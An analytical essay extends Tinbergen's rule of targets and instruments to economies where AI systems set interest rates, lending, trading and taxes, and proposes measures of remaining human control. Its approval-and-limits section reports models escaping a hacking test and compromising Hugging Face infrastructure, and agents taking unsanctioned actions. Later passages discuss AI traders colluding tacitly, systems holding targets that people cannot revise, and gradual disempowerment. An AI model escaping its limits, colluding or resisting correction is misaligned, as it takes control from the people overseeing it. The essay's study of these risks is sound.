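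A single disagreement can spoil this for the members. Suppose the central bank wants the external balance to improve by 2, while the ministry still wants 1. The ministry then spends more to bring the balance down, and the bank raises the interest rate to restrain the extra demand. In equilibrium, demand rises by 2.48 and the balance improves by 2.6, more than either authority wanted. Both would be better off if they agreed on 1.5 and kept demand on target. The regions gain no influence from the disagreement, because the ministry and the bank still determine both demand and the balance.

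### The n-country problem

In 1968, Mundell described the international monetary system as having one more instrument than it has targets. Each of *n* countries has an instrument, such as its interest rate or exchange rate. But one country's external surplus is another's deficit, as in Tinbergen's group of trading countries, so only *n* − 1 of their balances can be independent targets.

Suppose there are two countries, and the first country's surplus equals its own devaluation minus the other's. If both want a surplus of 1, the first devalues by 1, the second devalues by 2, the first raises its devaluation to 3, and so on, with each move working only until the other country responds. Acocella and colleagues warn that this can lead to economic warfare, and possibly to armed conflict.

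If both countries want balanced payments, there is no conflict, and any pair of equal devaluations is an equilibrium. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues study a larger version, in which each country wants to balance its own payments and keep the whole system stable. This version has infinitely many equilibria, because no country has a reason to change anything when every country's payments balance, and the countries' difficulty is to settle on one. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium exists, but their own discussion of agreed targets implies that there are infinitely many.

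They propose two remedies. An international institution can coordinate the countries' policies, or one country can fix its instrument and let the others adjust to it, which leaves *n* − 1 instruments for *n* − 1 balances. In their reading of history, the International Monetary Fund and the United States filled these roles under Bretton Woods, and Germany's central bank later anchored the European Monetary System.

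The second remedy works well when countries agree, but if they disagree, the country that gives up its instrument bears the consequences. If the first country in the example holds its exchange rate fixed, the second devalues by 1 and gets its surplus, leaving the first with a deficit of 1. An anchor country therefore has to be able and willing to accept whatever balance the others leave it.

The same count does not fit tariffs, though Di Bartolomeo and colleagues apply it to them. Payments balances must add up to zero, but all countries can raise their tariffs at once, so *n* tariffs are *n* independent quantities. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues claim that history confirms the count, because trade policy was stable under American leadership in the 1950s and 1960s and chaotic in the 1930s. But the 1930s also saw a depression, which gave governments a reason to protect jobs whether or not any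 country was leading. An exchange rate between two currencies is a better example, since two central banks with different wishes have only one rate to set.

### Limits, surprises and changes to the rules

The theorems come from linear models with quadratic losses, but the main argument needs only a party that has a definite desired value for each target and can reach it whatever the others do. A firm that wants profits as high as possible has no finite desired value. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo show that no equilibrium exists if a party can fully control a target of this kind, since it would keep pushing the target further unless something stopped it.

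In practice, every party faces costs and limits. In the original example, suppose A can move its free instrument by at most 8. A needs all 8 to hold *y* at 5 when H wants 2. If H's aim drops to 0, A can do no more, so H sets *h* at −4 and *y* falls to 4. While A is at its limit, each one-unit change in H's aim moves *y* by half a unit, as it would if A did not respond. A limit on A's instrument therefore gives H no influence over *y* until A reaches it and full influence after that, whereas a cost would give H a little influence throughout.

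Limits also produce an equilibrium when both instruments are free. If neither can move by more than 10, A goes to 10 and H to −8, and H gets the 2 it wants. If A can go as far as 20 but H is still limited to 10, H goes to −10, A sets *a* to 15, and A gets the 5 it wants. Which party prevails depends on how far each can move its instrument, and counting instruments does not show this.

A also has to know what H is doing. If H secretly changes its aim from 2 to 0 while A keeps *a* at 8, H can bring *y* down to 4 and keep it there until A notices. So a party that is neutral in equilibrium may have considerable influence for a while, and can regain it with each new surprise.

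Over several periods, it is harder to tell who controls what. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo regard their theorems as limit cases, because a party generally needs fewer instruments than targets to steer an economy over time. A party might therefore control more than a one-period count suggests, although its rivals can respond at every step. Di Bartolomeo, Acocella and Hughes Hallett (2005), in *Dynamic Controllability with Overlapping targets*, also found that small changes in the policy rule, or in how people form expectations, can make an equilibrium appear or disappear in a widely used model of monetary policy. An analyst who is unsure of these details should be cautious about declaring any party powerless.

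Nash equilibrium also leaves out bargaining. H and A could agree that H will leave its instrument alone and A will set *a* at 5, which cuts H's loss from 18 to 9 and leaves A no worse off. H could gain more by paying A to accept a lower *y*. If *y* is 3.5 and H still leaves its instrument alone, each has a loss of 2.25, so H could compensate A in full and still be much better off than before. The best compromise always lies halfway between the two aims, so a one-unit change in H's aim would again move the outcome by half a unit. But to make such a deal, H needs to have something A values and a way to hold A to the agreement.

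The theorems take as given who holds which instruments. Suppose H can pass a law that limits *a* to 2. H then leaves its own instrument at zero, and *y* is exactly 2. A parliament whose budget has no effect on inflation in equilibrium may still determine inflation if it can change the central bank's powers or target.

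## Economic instruments that AI systems already set or influence

The law usually settles who holds a public instrument. A parliament gives the central bank control of the interest rate, and the bank's governing body sets the rate by vote. But if the officials base their votes on the output of an AI system, the law no longer shows who determines the rate in practice. It is similarly unclear who makes lending decisions when a lender relies on a program to judge borrowers.

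An AI system can be involved in a decision to four different degrees. It may inform the decision with forecasts or other analysis, recommend a particular choice, carry out decisions within limits that people have fixed, or set the instrument alone. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, a set of conference slides, used a similar scale:

| Degree | Term on the slides | What people still do | Examples on the slides |
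|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Calculator | Decide | Spreadsheets, optimisation |
| Recommends | Advisor | Approve | Credit scoring, search ranking |
| Carries out within limits | Delegated agent | Set the objective | Algorithmic trading, pricing of advertisements |
| Sets alone | Autonomous actor | Leave the objective to the system | The most advanced AI systems, possibly |

Korinek judged that economies are moving rapidly from advisors to delegated agents, but gave no figures for the speed.

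The last row combines two kinds of freedom, setting goals and operating independently, which Donnat distinguishes in *Governing AI Economic Agency*. They can occur separately, as when a system has complete control over an instrument but people choose the target. Donnat also divides independence into eight functions, such as planning, deciding and executing, because a system that may only plan carries different risks from one that may only carry out somebody else's plan.

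### Interest-rate decisions

Central banks use AI mainly to inform their decisions. Since the end of 2022, staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) have included a machine-learning model in the analysis they prepare for monetary policy. The model uses 60 variables, including inflation expectations, costs and financial conditions, to estimate how likely inflation is to be well above or below the staff's forecast.

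The model is a quantile regression forest, which combines many decision trees built from different parts of the data. Each tree sorts past months into smaller and smaller groups, for example months with fast wage growth and, among these, months in which many firms planned to raise prices. The current month belongs in one of these groups, and the inflation that followed the other months in the group gives a range of likely outcomes. The forest can detect that fast wage growth matters more when firms also plan to raise prices, which a linear equation misses unless an economist adds a term for it.

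Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*, compared the model's ranges for 2025 with official projections of core inflation, which leaves out energy and food. In the second and fourth quarters, most or all of the range lay above the projection, and inflation turned out 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. When the projection was closer to the middle of the range, it was also closer to the outcome. The test covered only four quarters, and ECB economists ran it on their own model. The model also had fresher data, because staff updated it several times a quarter but made the official projections only once.

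In Tinbergen's equation, *y* = *Cx* + *b*, such a model improves the estimate of *b*, the outside influences, but does not estimate the multipliers, *C*. Theil traced most of the Dutch planning bureau's errors to *b*, so better estimates of it are valuable. Because of certainty equivalence, a warning that inflation may exceed the projection should change policy only if it raises the average forecast, or if the bank considers too much inflation worse than too little.

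The ECB's Governing Council makes the decision, and on 30 April 2026 it left its three key rates unchanged (ECB, *Economic Bulletin Issue 3, 2026*). A vote by people does not show how much a model influenced them. In the central bank example at the beginning, where each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, raising the inflation forecast by 0.2 points would require raising the interest rate by 0.4 points. A committee that always followed this arithmetic would in effect let the forecaster set the rate. Arce and colleagues do not report how often the model changed a decision, so its influence on interest rates is unknown.

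The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* lists similar uses in the United States. Since 2019 the Division of Monetary Affairs has used machine learning to estimate the probability that an unnamed economic event will occur within twelve months. Since October 2024 it has also measured how positive or negative banks sound in their earnings presentations. Other staff use AI to turn manufacturers' survey answers and reports of supply bottlenecks into numerical series. More than a thousand people at the Federal Reserve Board use chatbots to draft and summarise documents or write code. The Board reported no uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. Federal Reserve officials on the Federal Open Market Committee still vote on the interest rate.

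Bloomberg Government's *Fed Moves to System-Wide Deployment of AI, Governor Waller Says* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve is introducing AI throughout its organisation under shared standards, while monetary policy and economic research remain decentralised. The Fed has strict rules about sensitive information. American Banker's *Fed's Waller says AI at central bank has strict guardrails* quotes Christopher Waller, a Fed governor: "They won't even let me use it to clean up my email."

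Surveys differ on how common AI is at central banks. According to Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, a 2026 comparison of 31 central banks, most of their economics departments now use machine learning or other AI alongside traditional models. But finews.asia's *Limited AI Use at Major Central Banks* describes a survey in which more than 60 per cent of responding central banks said AI tools did not yet support their core operations. Those that did use AI used it mainly for basic work, such as summarising data. Both results may be right, since an economist can try out a forecasting model long before the bank relies on it.

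AI systems have made interest-rate decisions by themselves only in simulation. In 2025 Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair built a version of the Federal Open Market Committee from AI agents, gave it economic data and financial news, and had it re-enact the July 2025 meeting. When they added political pressure, the agents disagreed more and dissented more often. Kazinnik and Sinclair concluded, according to a Reuters report by Leika Kihara, that the real Federal Reserve is only partially insulated from politics. The simulation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because language models learn from what people have written about central banks and may simply reproduce common beliefs about political pressure. It is better evidence about AI committees, whose votes can evidently change under pressure.

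No central bank is known to let an AI system set its interest rate, alone or within limits. Kihara writes that few central banks may be ready for it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, expects them to rely in the near term on assistants that leave people in charge. In its 2025 report to the G20 countries, *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, the BIS writes that autonomous agents could take over narrowly defined tasks in the medium term. It also mentions an experiment in which simple AI agents managed a bank's cash in a payment system. The agents kept some money in reserve and weighed the cost of holding it against the cost of delaying payments, much as a human cash manager would.

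### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors influence the economy by changing how much banks can lend. Suppose a bank must hold $10 of capital for every $100 of loans and holds exactly that. If the supervisor orders it to set aside $1 more for expected losses, its capital falls by $1 and it can support $10 less in loans.

Brazil's central bank uses a system called ADAM to identify borrowers whose lenders have underestimated likely losses. Supervisors then decide whether to demand that the banks set aside more to cover those losses. The Federal Reserve uses a system that calculates the expected range for each figure a bank reports, so that an analyst can check the figures outside it. In a pilot that began in July 2024, another system classifies banks by how closely they resemble banks known to engage in novel activities.

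Even when an official signs every order, such systems influence which banks receive one. If a system does not flag a bank, the bank may escape a demand that an examiner reading the same files would have made, without anyone having signed a decision to leave it alone.

Claims about how well these tools work often rest on artificial data. The BIS's Project Aurora, for example, tested methods for detecting money laundering on simulated payments pooled from several banks and countries. The AI models found up to three times as many complex schemes as the usual fixed rules, with up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. Much of the gain came from pooling the banks' data, which shows payment chains that no single bank can see. To pool real data, banks would have to overcome differences in data standards and legal limits on sharing customers' data.

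### Lending and trading

Most public instruments work through private decisions, so those decisions affect the multipliers. A lower interest rate increases house-building only if banks offer cheaper loans and approve enough applicants.

Korinek classes credit scoring as advice that a person approves. It is hard to find out what that advice is based on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's August 2026 Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier notes that a lender can often find changes to a rejected application that would have led to acceptance. But this does not necessarily reveal how the system reached its result. A central bank has the same difficulty with thousands of applicants at once when it wants to know how lenders will respond to its next rate change.

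Delegation has gone furthest in trading, where firms set an objective and a program places the individual orders. According to Brunnermeier, algorithmic market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell, supply most of the market's liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price much). He argues that human traders could not replace them quickly, so switching off all AI trading would probably do more harm than good. Most algorithmic trading predates today's AI. The American "Flash Crash" of May 2010 and the sudden jump in US government bond prices in 2014 involved older fast trading programs.

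Newer experiments test whether self-learning trading systems would coordinate without being told to. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues that compared large language models with Q-learning programs, which try out actions and gradually favour those that have worked best. The Q-learning programs coordinated more, while the language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Brunnermeier also draws on a 2025 study of tacit collusion among AI traders by Dou, Goldstein and Ji to argue that such traders could drive up a price and then sell without ever communicating. These results show that a regulator would have to know which design the traders use as well as how many there are, but they come from simulated settings and do not measure how often real trading systems collude.

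Private systems also serve their operators' targets. Korinek gives the example of a screening algorithm that sorts people efficiently but in a biased way, so it achieves its operator's goal but harms society. A lender's system may likewise restrict credit in a recession to protect the lender, just when the government wants more lending.

### Approval and limits

A requirement for human approval may change little. An official who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Brunnermeier points out that people asked to approve too many decisions start approving them automatically, while a system that rarely needs approval may act unchecked in the cases that matter most. If nobody can explain the system's proposal, even a careful official approves it blindly and is liable for a decision they don't control.

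Limits on what a system may do can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for solutions to the test. The following month, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Neither case involved economic decisions, and the testers had switched off or weakened some safeguards. Brunnermeier uses the cases to argue that a financial institution cannot assume its systems will stay within their bounds. An AI system that officially carries out decisions within limits may therefore have more control than its operator intended.

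### How interest rates reach spending

Much of the effect of an interest-rate change depends on what investors expect to happen next. In Brunnermeier's account, a central bank sets a short-term rate and indicates how it will respond to future events. Investors combine this with their own information and decide which bonds and other assets to hold. Their trades determine long-term interest rates and the extra return investors require for taking risks. Both affect how much households and firms spend. If investors expect a change in advance, long-term rates may move before the bank acts.

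The bank also learns from investors. Suppose long-term rates fall by 0.4 points because investors have private news of weaker demand. If the bank knows that each unit of bad news lowers rates by 0.2 points, it can infer that there were two units. But if AI systems do much of the trading, and each unit could lower rates by anything from 0.1 to 0.4 points, the same fall could mean anything from one unit of bad news to four.

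Brunnermeier calls the underlying problem asymmetric understanding. One party can predict how another will respond, but the other cannot predict the first because it lacks the concepts to make sense of the first party's decisions. His standard example is a 2016 match in the board game Go, in which professional commentators thought the AlphaGo program's thirty-seventh move was a mistake, but it later proved important in AlphaGo's victory. In financial markets, AI traders could learn a central bank's habits from decades of speeches, minutes and decisions, while the bank would have no comparable way to study the traders.

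This could weaken monetary policy when the interests of investors and the central bank conflict. If investors borrow so heavily that a higher interest rate would cause a financial crisis, the bank may not dare to raise the rate even when inflation is too high. Brunnermeier fears that AI traders could deliberately work together to create such a situation without anyone noticing until it was too late. He also thinks the Lucas critique would apply more strongly, because AI systems adapt to new policies faster than people do and have objectives that economists cannot easily model.

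AI makes central banks easier to predict, most clearly through their announcements. The BIS retrained openly available language models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers. The models' accuracy with monetary terms rose from 50–60 per cent to about 90 per cent, and they became better at forecasting how markets would respond to policy announcements. Brunnermeier suggests that investors could similarly use simulations like Kazinnik and Sinclair's to forecast the Federal Reserve's decisions. He concludes that deliberate vagueness will stop working. Central banks have often left it unclear whether they would rescue a bank, so that bankers would not count on a rescue, but an AI system may be able to work out the answer from the central bank's past behaviour.

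The interest-rate multiplier could rise or fall as a result. Investors who predict the central bank better will move long-term rates sooner and by closer to the right amount, which makes ordinary policy stronger. But the same knowledge helps investors who want to force the bank into a policy it would not otherwise choose. Brunnermeier describes his paper as a speculative study of a bad scenario and does not estimate how far markets have moved towards it. He says that the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks, and he leaves measuring the gap in understanding to future research.

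The argument also depends on central banks remaining unable to explain what the trading systems do. In the Go match, experts eventually worked out the reasoning behind the move, and Brunnermeier accepts that the asymmetry then disappeared. Whether central banks could do the same depends on how often the trading systems change.

Most of the public debate among central bankers is about AI's effects on *b*, not on the multiplier. According to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026), policymakers disagree about how soon AI will affect prices and whether it will raise them before it lowers them. Spending on data centres adds to demand now, and higher productivity may reduce costs later.

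### How much taxes on wages can raise

AI could also weaken taxes on labour income, on which rich countries rely heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, examined what happens if machines become able to do practically all economically valuable work. In their model, labour receives a share 1 − α of output and capital receives α. A tax on wages at rate τ therefore raises (1 − α)τ of output. It also discourages work. If ε measures how strongly working hours respond to the share of wages that people keep, output is proportional to

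(1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α))

The exponent includes 1 − α because output depends less on hours worked when labour's share is small. Total revenue is proportional to τ times this expression, and it is highest when

τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α))

At that rate, the tax raises

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α))

of output. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the limits are as follows:

| Labour's share of output | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue (% of output) |
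|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50 |
| 40% | 83% | 33 |
| 20% | 91% | 18 |
| 5% | 98% | 5 |

The first row is close to today's economy, where capital's share is about a third. All taxes in the United States raise about 25 per cent of output. With the same ε, a tax on wages alone could raise that much until labour's share fell below 29 per cent, but at that share the rate would have to be about 88 per cent.

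A government's tax would have a smaller multiplier long before it reached this limit. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, raising the rate by one point brings in about 0.57 per cent of output when labour's share is 67 per cent, but 0.19 per cent when it is 20 per cent. At the lower share, a finance ministry would have to change the rate by three times as much to raise the same share of output.

These limits are shares of output, which AI might greatly increase. If output quadrupled while labour's share fell from 67 to 20 per cent, the maximum revenue from the tax would rise by about 45 per cent in absolute terms. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that absolute wages may rise or fall. They still expect governments to look for other revenue, because a falling labour share would probably increase inequality and the demand for redistribution.

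The calculation shows what follows from a lower labour share, but it is not evidence that the share will fall. Korinek and Lockwood say that many experts, though not all, predict that AI will displace a significant amount of labour. They also say that some demand for human work may remain even if machines can do everything. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers concern about tax revenue "likely overstated" and advises governments not to change their tax base on the assumption that labour income will decline. A government can follow that advice and still monitor labour's share, since the tax would weaken gradually.

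If the share falls, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes. Replacing all US taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent. In their model, a constant tax at this rate has the same effect as a 27 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth, so it can reach people who live off capital.

This equivalence also reduces the number of independent instruments. The model has four taxes, on wages, consumption, capital income and existing wealth, but a combination of the taxes on wages and existing wealth can reproduce the consumption tax. The capital income tax has a separate effect, but it discourages saving, and a government with unrestricted consumption taxes can always do better without it. Korinek and Lockwood therefore work with two taxes, on wages and on consumption. As labour's share approaches zero, the wage tax loses its effect, leaving only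 the consumption tax. Governments may then want to tax capital income if evasion or administrative costs prevent them from taxing consumption heavily enough.

In a more distant scenario, if AI systems owned capital and used most of what they produced for their own purposes, there would be little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 per cent. If that capital would otherwise grow by 10 per cent a year, a 4 per cent tax would leave it growing by about 6 per cent.

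## What the rule implies when AI systems hold the instruments

To apply Tinbergen's rule to an economy in which AI systems set some of the instruments, one can split his equation by who sets what:

*y* = *Hh* + *Aa* + *b*

Here *h* lists the instruments that people set, and *a* lists those that AI systems set. The matrices *H* and *A* contain their multipliers, and *b* is again the effect of outside influences. If the rank of *H* equals the number of targets and *a* stays fixed, people can bring the targets to any values they choose. Otherwise, the outcome also depends on how the AI systems set *a*.

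Giving AI systems a separate term is a choice. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, on the basis of their function. A system that decides on loans and job applications with little human involvement has effects that used to come from organised human institutions, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Only function matters for Tinbergen's rule too, but it differs from system to system. A system that carries out people's instructions extends their control, and it becomes a separate party only when it uses its instruments for something else.

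In the model economy with *k* = 0.5, suppose the finance ministry sets public spending and an AI system sets the interest rate. People again want demand to rise by 2 and the external balance to improve by 1, but public spending alone cannot achieve both.

### Targets that people can revise

Suppose the system brings the external balance to whatever value people choose. The ministry raises spending by 5.2, the system raises the interest rate by 3.2 points, and the economy meets both targets. If people later decide that an improvement of 0.5 is enough, they change the instruction. Spending then needs to rise by only 4.2 and the interest rate by 2.2 points. People no longer set the interest rate, but the instruction replaces it as an instrument and moves the external balance one for one, so they still have two independent instruments for two targets. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)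 makes the same distinction: people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to alter objectives, rules and authority.

Governments already delegate in this way to central banks. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) distinguishes goal independence, the freedom to choose what monetary policy should achieve, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to achieve it. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government set its inflation target. The US Federal Reserve had both, since its mandate was vague enough to leave it considerable freedom over its goals. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

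Debelle and Fischer favoured the New Zealand arrangement. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law required the central bank to pursue monetary stability and where the bank controlled its own instruments. The rules for appointing governors made no clear difference. The evidence is weak because countries that dislike inflation may also write such laws. When the regression included the other measures of independence, the estimated effect of the stability mandate was 1.8 percentage points, hardly more than its standard error of 1.7.

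Debelle and Fischer had a better argument for leaving the goals to elected governments. When Germany brought inflation down in the early 1980s, it lost output worth 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of reduction, compared with 1.8 per cent in the United States. Yet Germany's central bank was the more independent of the two, and financial markets trusted it to fight inflation. Debelle and Fischer concluded that a bank isolated from politics should not decide how much output to sacrifice for lower inflation. An AI system with one interest rate and two targets would face the same kind of decision. The weight given to each target can determine even whether the system raises or lowers the rate, so a government that set both targets but let the system choose the weights would give it a good deal of goal independence.

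People can also keep the power to overrule an AI system. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by Susanne Lohmann in which the government can override the central bank but suffers a loss if it does. The government never overrides the bank in this model, because the threat makes the bank respond more strongly to large shocks. The threat works because the bank wants to avoid being overruled. A similar threat would work on the company or officials who run an AI system, but it would work on the system itself only if training had made the system respond to such threats.

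Delegation can even increase people's control. Tobin's government could not lower unemployment and inflation together because all its instruments acted through total demand. Suppose an AI system could direct wage subsidies each week to the towns and trades with the most idle workers, which no ministry could do by hand. One unit of demand created this way might lower unemployment by 0.5 points, as any other unit would, but raise inflation by 0.1 points instead of 0.3. The government could then add 3 units of targeted demand and remove 1 unit of general demand, which would lower unemployment by 1 point and leave inflation unchanged.

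All this assumes that people have stated their targets correctly. With the import duty as a third instrument, any interest-rate increase and duty that add up to 3.2 meet the targets for demand and the external balance. A system that controlled all three instruments and knew only those two targets might choose an interest-rate increase of 12 points and a duty of −8.8, which would ruin the house-builders. People could add the interest rate to the list of targets once they noticed the bankruptcies, but they might not notice if nobody recorded them. Korinek gives the example of a recommendation engine that holds users' attention but polarises them. Its operator has full control over attention, which it measures, but society has no control over the polarisation it cares about.

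### A fixed rule

People might also give an AI system a rule and then lose the ability to change it, for instance because too many contracts depend on it. Take one target and two instruments, *y* = *h* + *a*, and let the system follow the rule

*a* = −9(*y* − 5)

When *y* is below 5, the system pushes it up by nine times the gap. Putting the rule into the first equation gives

*y* = 4.5 + 0.1*h*

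Each unit of *h* now moves *y* by 0.1, compared with 1 without the system. To bring *y* to 2, people have to set *h* at −25, instead of the 2 that would have been enough before. If *h* can move by no more than 6 in either direction, they can only choose values of *y* between 3.9 and 5.1. But the rank condition still holds, because the rank of their multiplier matrix is 1, the same as the number of targets.

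The same is true with many targets. If the systems follow the rule *a* = −*K*(*y* − *s*), where *K* is a matrix of response strengths and *s* a list of fixed values, people's multiplier matrix changes from *H* to

(*I* + *AK*)⁻¹*H*

Multiplying a matrix by an invertible matrix does not change its rank, so the systems' responses, however strong, do not affect whether the rank condition holds.

The rule's advantage is that it weakens outside disturbances by the same factor. An oil shock that would have moved *y* by 1 now moves it by only 0.1. But because the system responds only to *y*, it counteracts a deliberate policy just as it does a shock.

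Control depends on who can amend the rule. People would regain it if they could change the 5, since each unit of change in that number moves *y* by 0.9, nine times the effect of a unit change in *h*. Debelle and Fischer remark that a fixed monetary rule needs only "a technical institute" to carry it out, not an independent central bank.

### Targets that people cannot revise

Suppose the system in the model economy keeps the external balance 3 above its original level, and people cannot change this target. The system may have the target because its owner profits from the inflow of foreign money, or because its training gave it an aim that nobody intended. Whatever the ministry spends, the system adjusts the interest rate until the balance is 3. Demand is then 0.625*g* − 3.75. People can still raise demand by 2 if they increase public spending by 9.2, but they cannot influence the external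 balance. An import duty does not help, because the system cuts the interest rate by 0.625 points for every point of duty, which returns the balance to 3.

This is the neutrality theorem with an AI system as the controlling party. With one instrument and one target, the system takes control of that target away from people. To control demand as well, it would need a second independent instrument. If its objective also penalizes moving the instrument, people keep some influence, because the outcome is again a weighted average that includes their aim.

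AI systems will have many different owners and aims, but disagreement among them only affects where the outcome ends up and gives people no more influence over it. Suppose again that there is a single target, which people want to be 2, and that people and ten AI systems each hold an instrument with a cost of 1. If all the systems aim at 5, the outcome is 4.33. If their aims are scattered evenly around 2, the outcome is 1.83, which is close to what people want. But if people change their minds and want 0, it falls only to 1.67. Whether or not the systems agree, each unit of change in people's aim moves the outcome by 1/12. People gain influence only if some of the systems adopt their new aim. If five of the ten do, each unit of change moves the outcome by one half.

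The same example helps answer the objection that nobody ever controlled markets. Suppose eleven people each used to hold one of the eleven instruments, and each had a different aim. Changing their own aim by one unit moved the outcome by only 1/12 of a unit, so none of them was in control, but together their aims had 11/12 of the weight. If ten of the instruments pass to AI systems with other aims, people's share of the weight drops to 1/12. The person who still holds an instrument might not notice any difference between human and AI rivals, but people as a whole have lost most of their influence.

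### Laws, owners and off switches

Laws, ownership and the power to replace a system are also instruments. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that people own and AI systems run. If a system's goals diverge from the owner's, the owner can withdraw the company's assets as dividends and dissolve the company.

A variation on the two-party example shows what this power is worth. An AI system can hold *y* at 5 with no loss to itself. People want 2, and their loss is (*y* − 2)² + *h*². If they leave the system on and *h* at zero, their loss is 9. If they switch the system off, they can set *h* at 1, and their loss is 2 plus whatever they lose by doing without the system. They should therefore switch it off if doing without it adds less than 7 to their loss.

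As in Lohmann's model, the threat of switching the system off may give people considerable influence even if they never do it. If doing without the system adds 3 to people's loss, they will tolerate a loss of up to 5 before they switch it off. To avoid being switched off, the system must then keep *y* at 4.24 or lower. If people's aim falls to 0, that limit falls to 1.73.

The threat stops working when people can no longer manage without the system. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could happen. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, firms need still more AI to keep up, and people entrust it with more and more critical decisions. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its own security. In the example, once the cost exceeds 7, a system can hold *y* at 5 as if there were no switch.

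An off switch stops everything the system does, so people cannot use it to correct one target and leave the others alone. They could add laws that limit particular instruments, but each law needs someone who can detect violations and enforce it.

Another problem with ownership is that it gives control only to the owners. If one person owned all the AI systems, every instrument in the economy would serve a human's aims, but everyone else would be in the position the neutrality theorem describes. Any count of human-held instruments therefore depends on which humans are included.

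### Measuring how much control is left

The rank condition is either met or not, so it cannot show a gradual loss of control. A measure that declines along with people's influence would be more useful. The two measures proposed here are inferred from the algebra of Tinbergen's rule and are not established indicators.

One candidate is the smallest singular value of the human multiplier matrix, calculated after the AI systems have responded. Suppose people try every combination of changes to their instruments that has a size of one, where size is the square root of the sum of squares. With two instruments and two targets, the resulting outcomes form an ellipse. The smallest singular value is half the ellipse's shortest axis, so it measures people's influence in the direction where they have the least. Its inverse is the size of the instrument change they need to move the targets by one unit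 in that direction.

In the model economy, suppose people hold public spending and the import duty. The AI system raises the interest rate by a certain number of points for every 1 per cent of national income by which the external balance falls short of a fixed value:

| Strength of the system's response | Rank of people's multiplier matrix | Smallest singular value | Instrument change needed in the hardest direction |
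|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.064 | 16 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.007 | 143 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | Impossible |

The rank changes only in the last row, where the system controls the external balance completely. People lose any practical influence over the external balance well before that. After the first row, the largest singular value stays close to 0.9 because people can still influence demand.

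The numbers depend on the units of measurement. A fair comparison would express each instrument as a share of the range over which people can move it, and each target as a multiple of the smallest change that matters to them.

The matrix must also include the instructions that people can give the system. If the system holds the external balance at a value that people choose, it cancels the effects that public spending and the duty have on the balance, just as a system that did not follow instructions would. The smallest singular value is zero if the matrix includes only these two instruments. It is 0.50, slightly higher than without any AI system, if the matrix includes the instruction as a third.

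A second measure avoids this problem. It is how far an outcome moves when people change their aim by one unit, and it can be measured without knowing what the system is trying to do. It is 1 for a system that follows people's instructions and 0 for one that neutralises their policy. For the ten systems with aims of their own, it was 1/12. But it can be observed only when people's aims change. If people want 5 and the system would hold *y* at 5 anyway, the outcome matches their aim, but they can't tell from it who is in control. A government could find out by changing a target slightly, in one region for example, and watching whether the outcome follows.

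Other graded measures already exist. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the share of all labour income that goes to humans, counting the work of AI systems as labour. The paper assumes that wages fall exponentially as AI takes over more of the work. This share is easier to calculate than a singular value, but it measures income rather than control. If AI systems did all the work and pursued targets that people could revise, people's share would be zero even though they remained in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates effective human influence directly, from 0 to 1, but does not specify how that influence is distributed among people.

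### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. At present, these institutions serve human interests reasonably well, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

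If AI can do most of this work better, both reasons weaken. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Companies that gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion, so a loss of human influence in one area spreads to others. The outcomes range from people staying prosperous but no longer deciding what the economy is for to, at worst, people being unable to obtain the resources they need to survive.

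Tinbergen's rule and its extensions support part of this. If instruments pass to systems that do not follow people's aims, people's influence declines step by step, even if the systems have no plan or common goal. The ten AI systems reduced people's weight in the outcome to 1/12 whether or not the systems agreed with one another. People can also lose influence while the economy still meets their targets, so prosperity does not show that they are in control.

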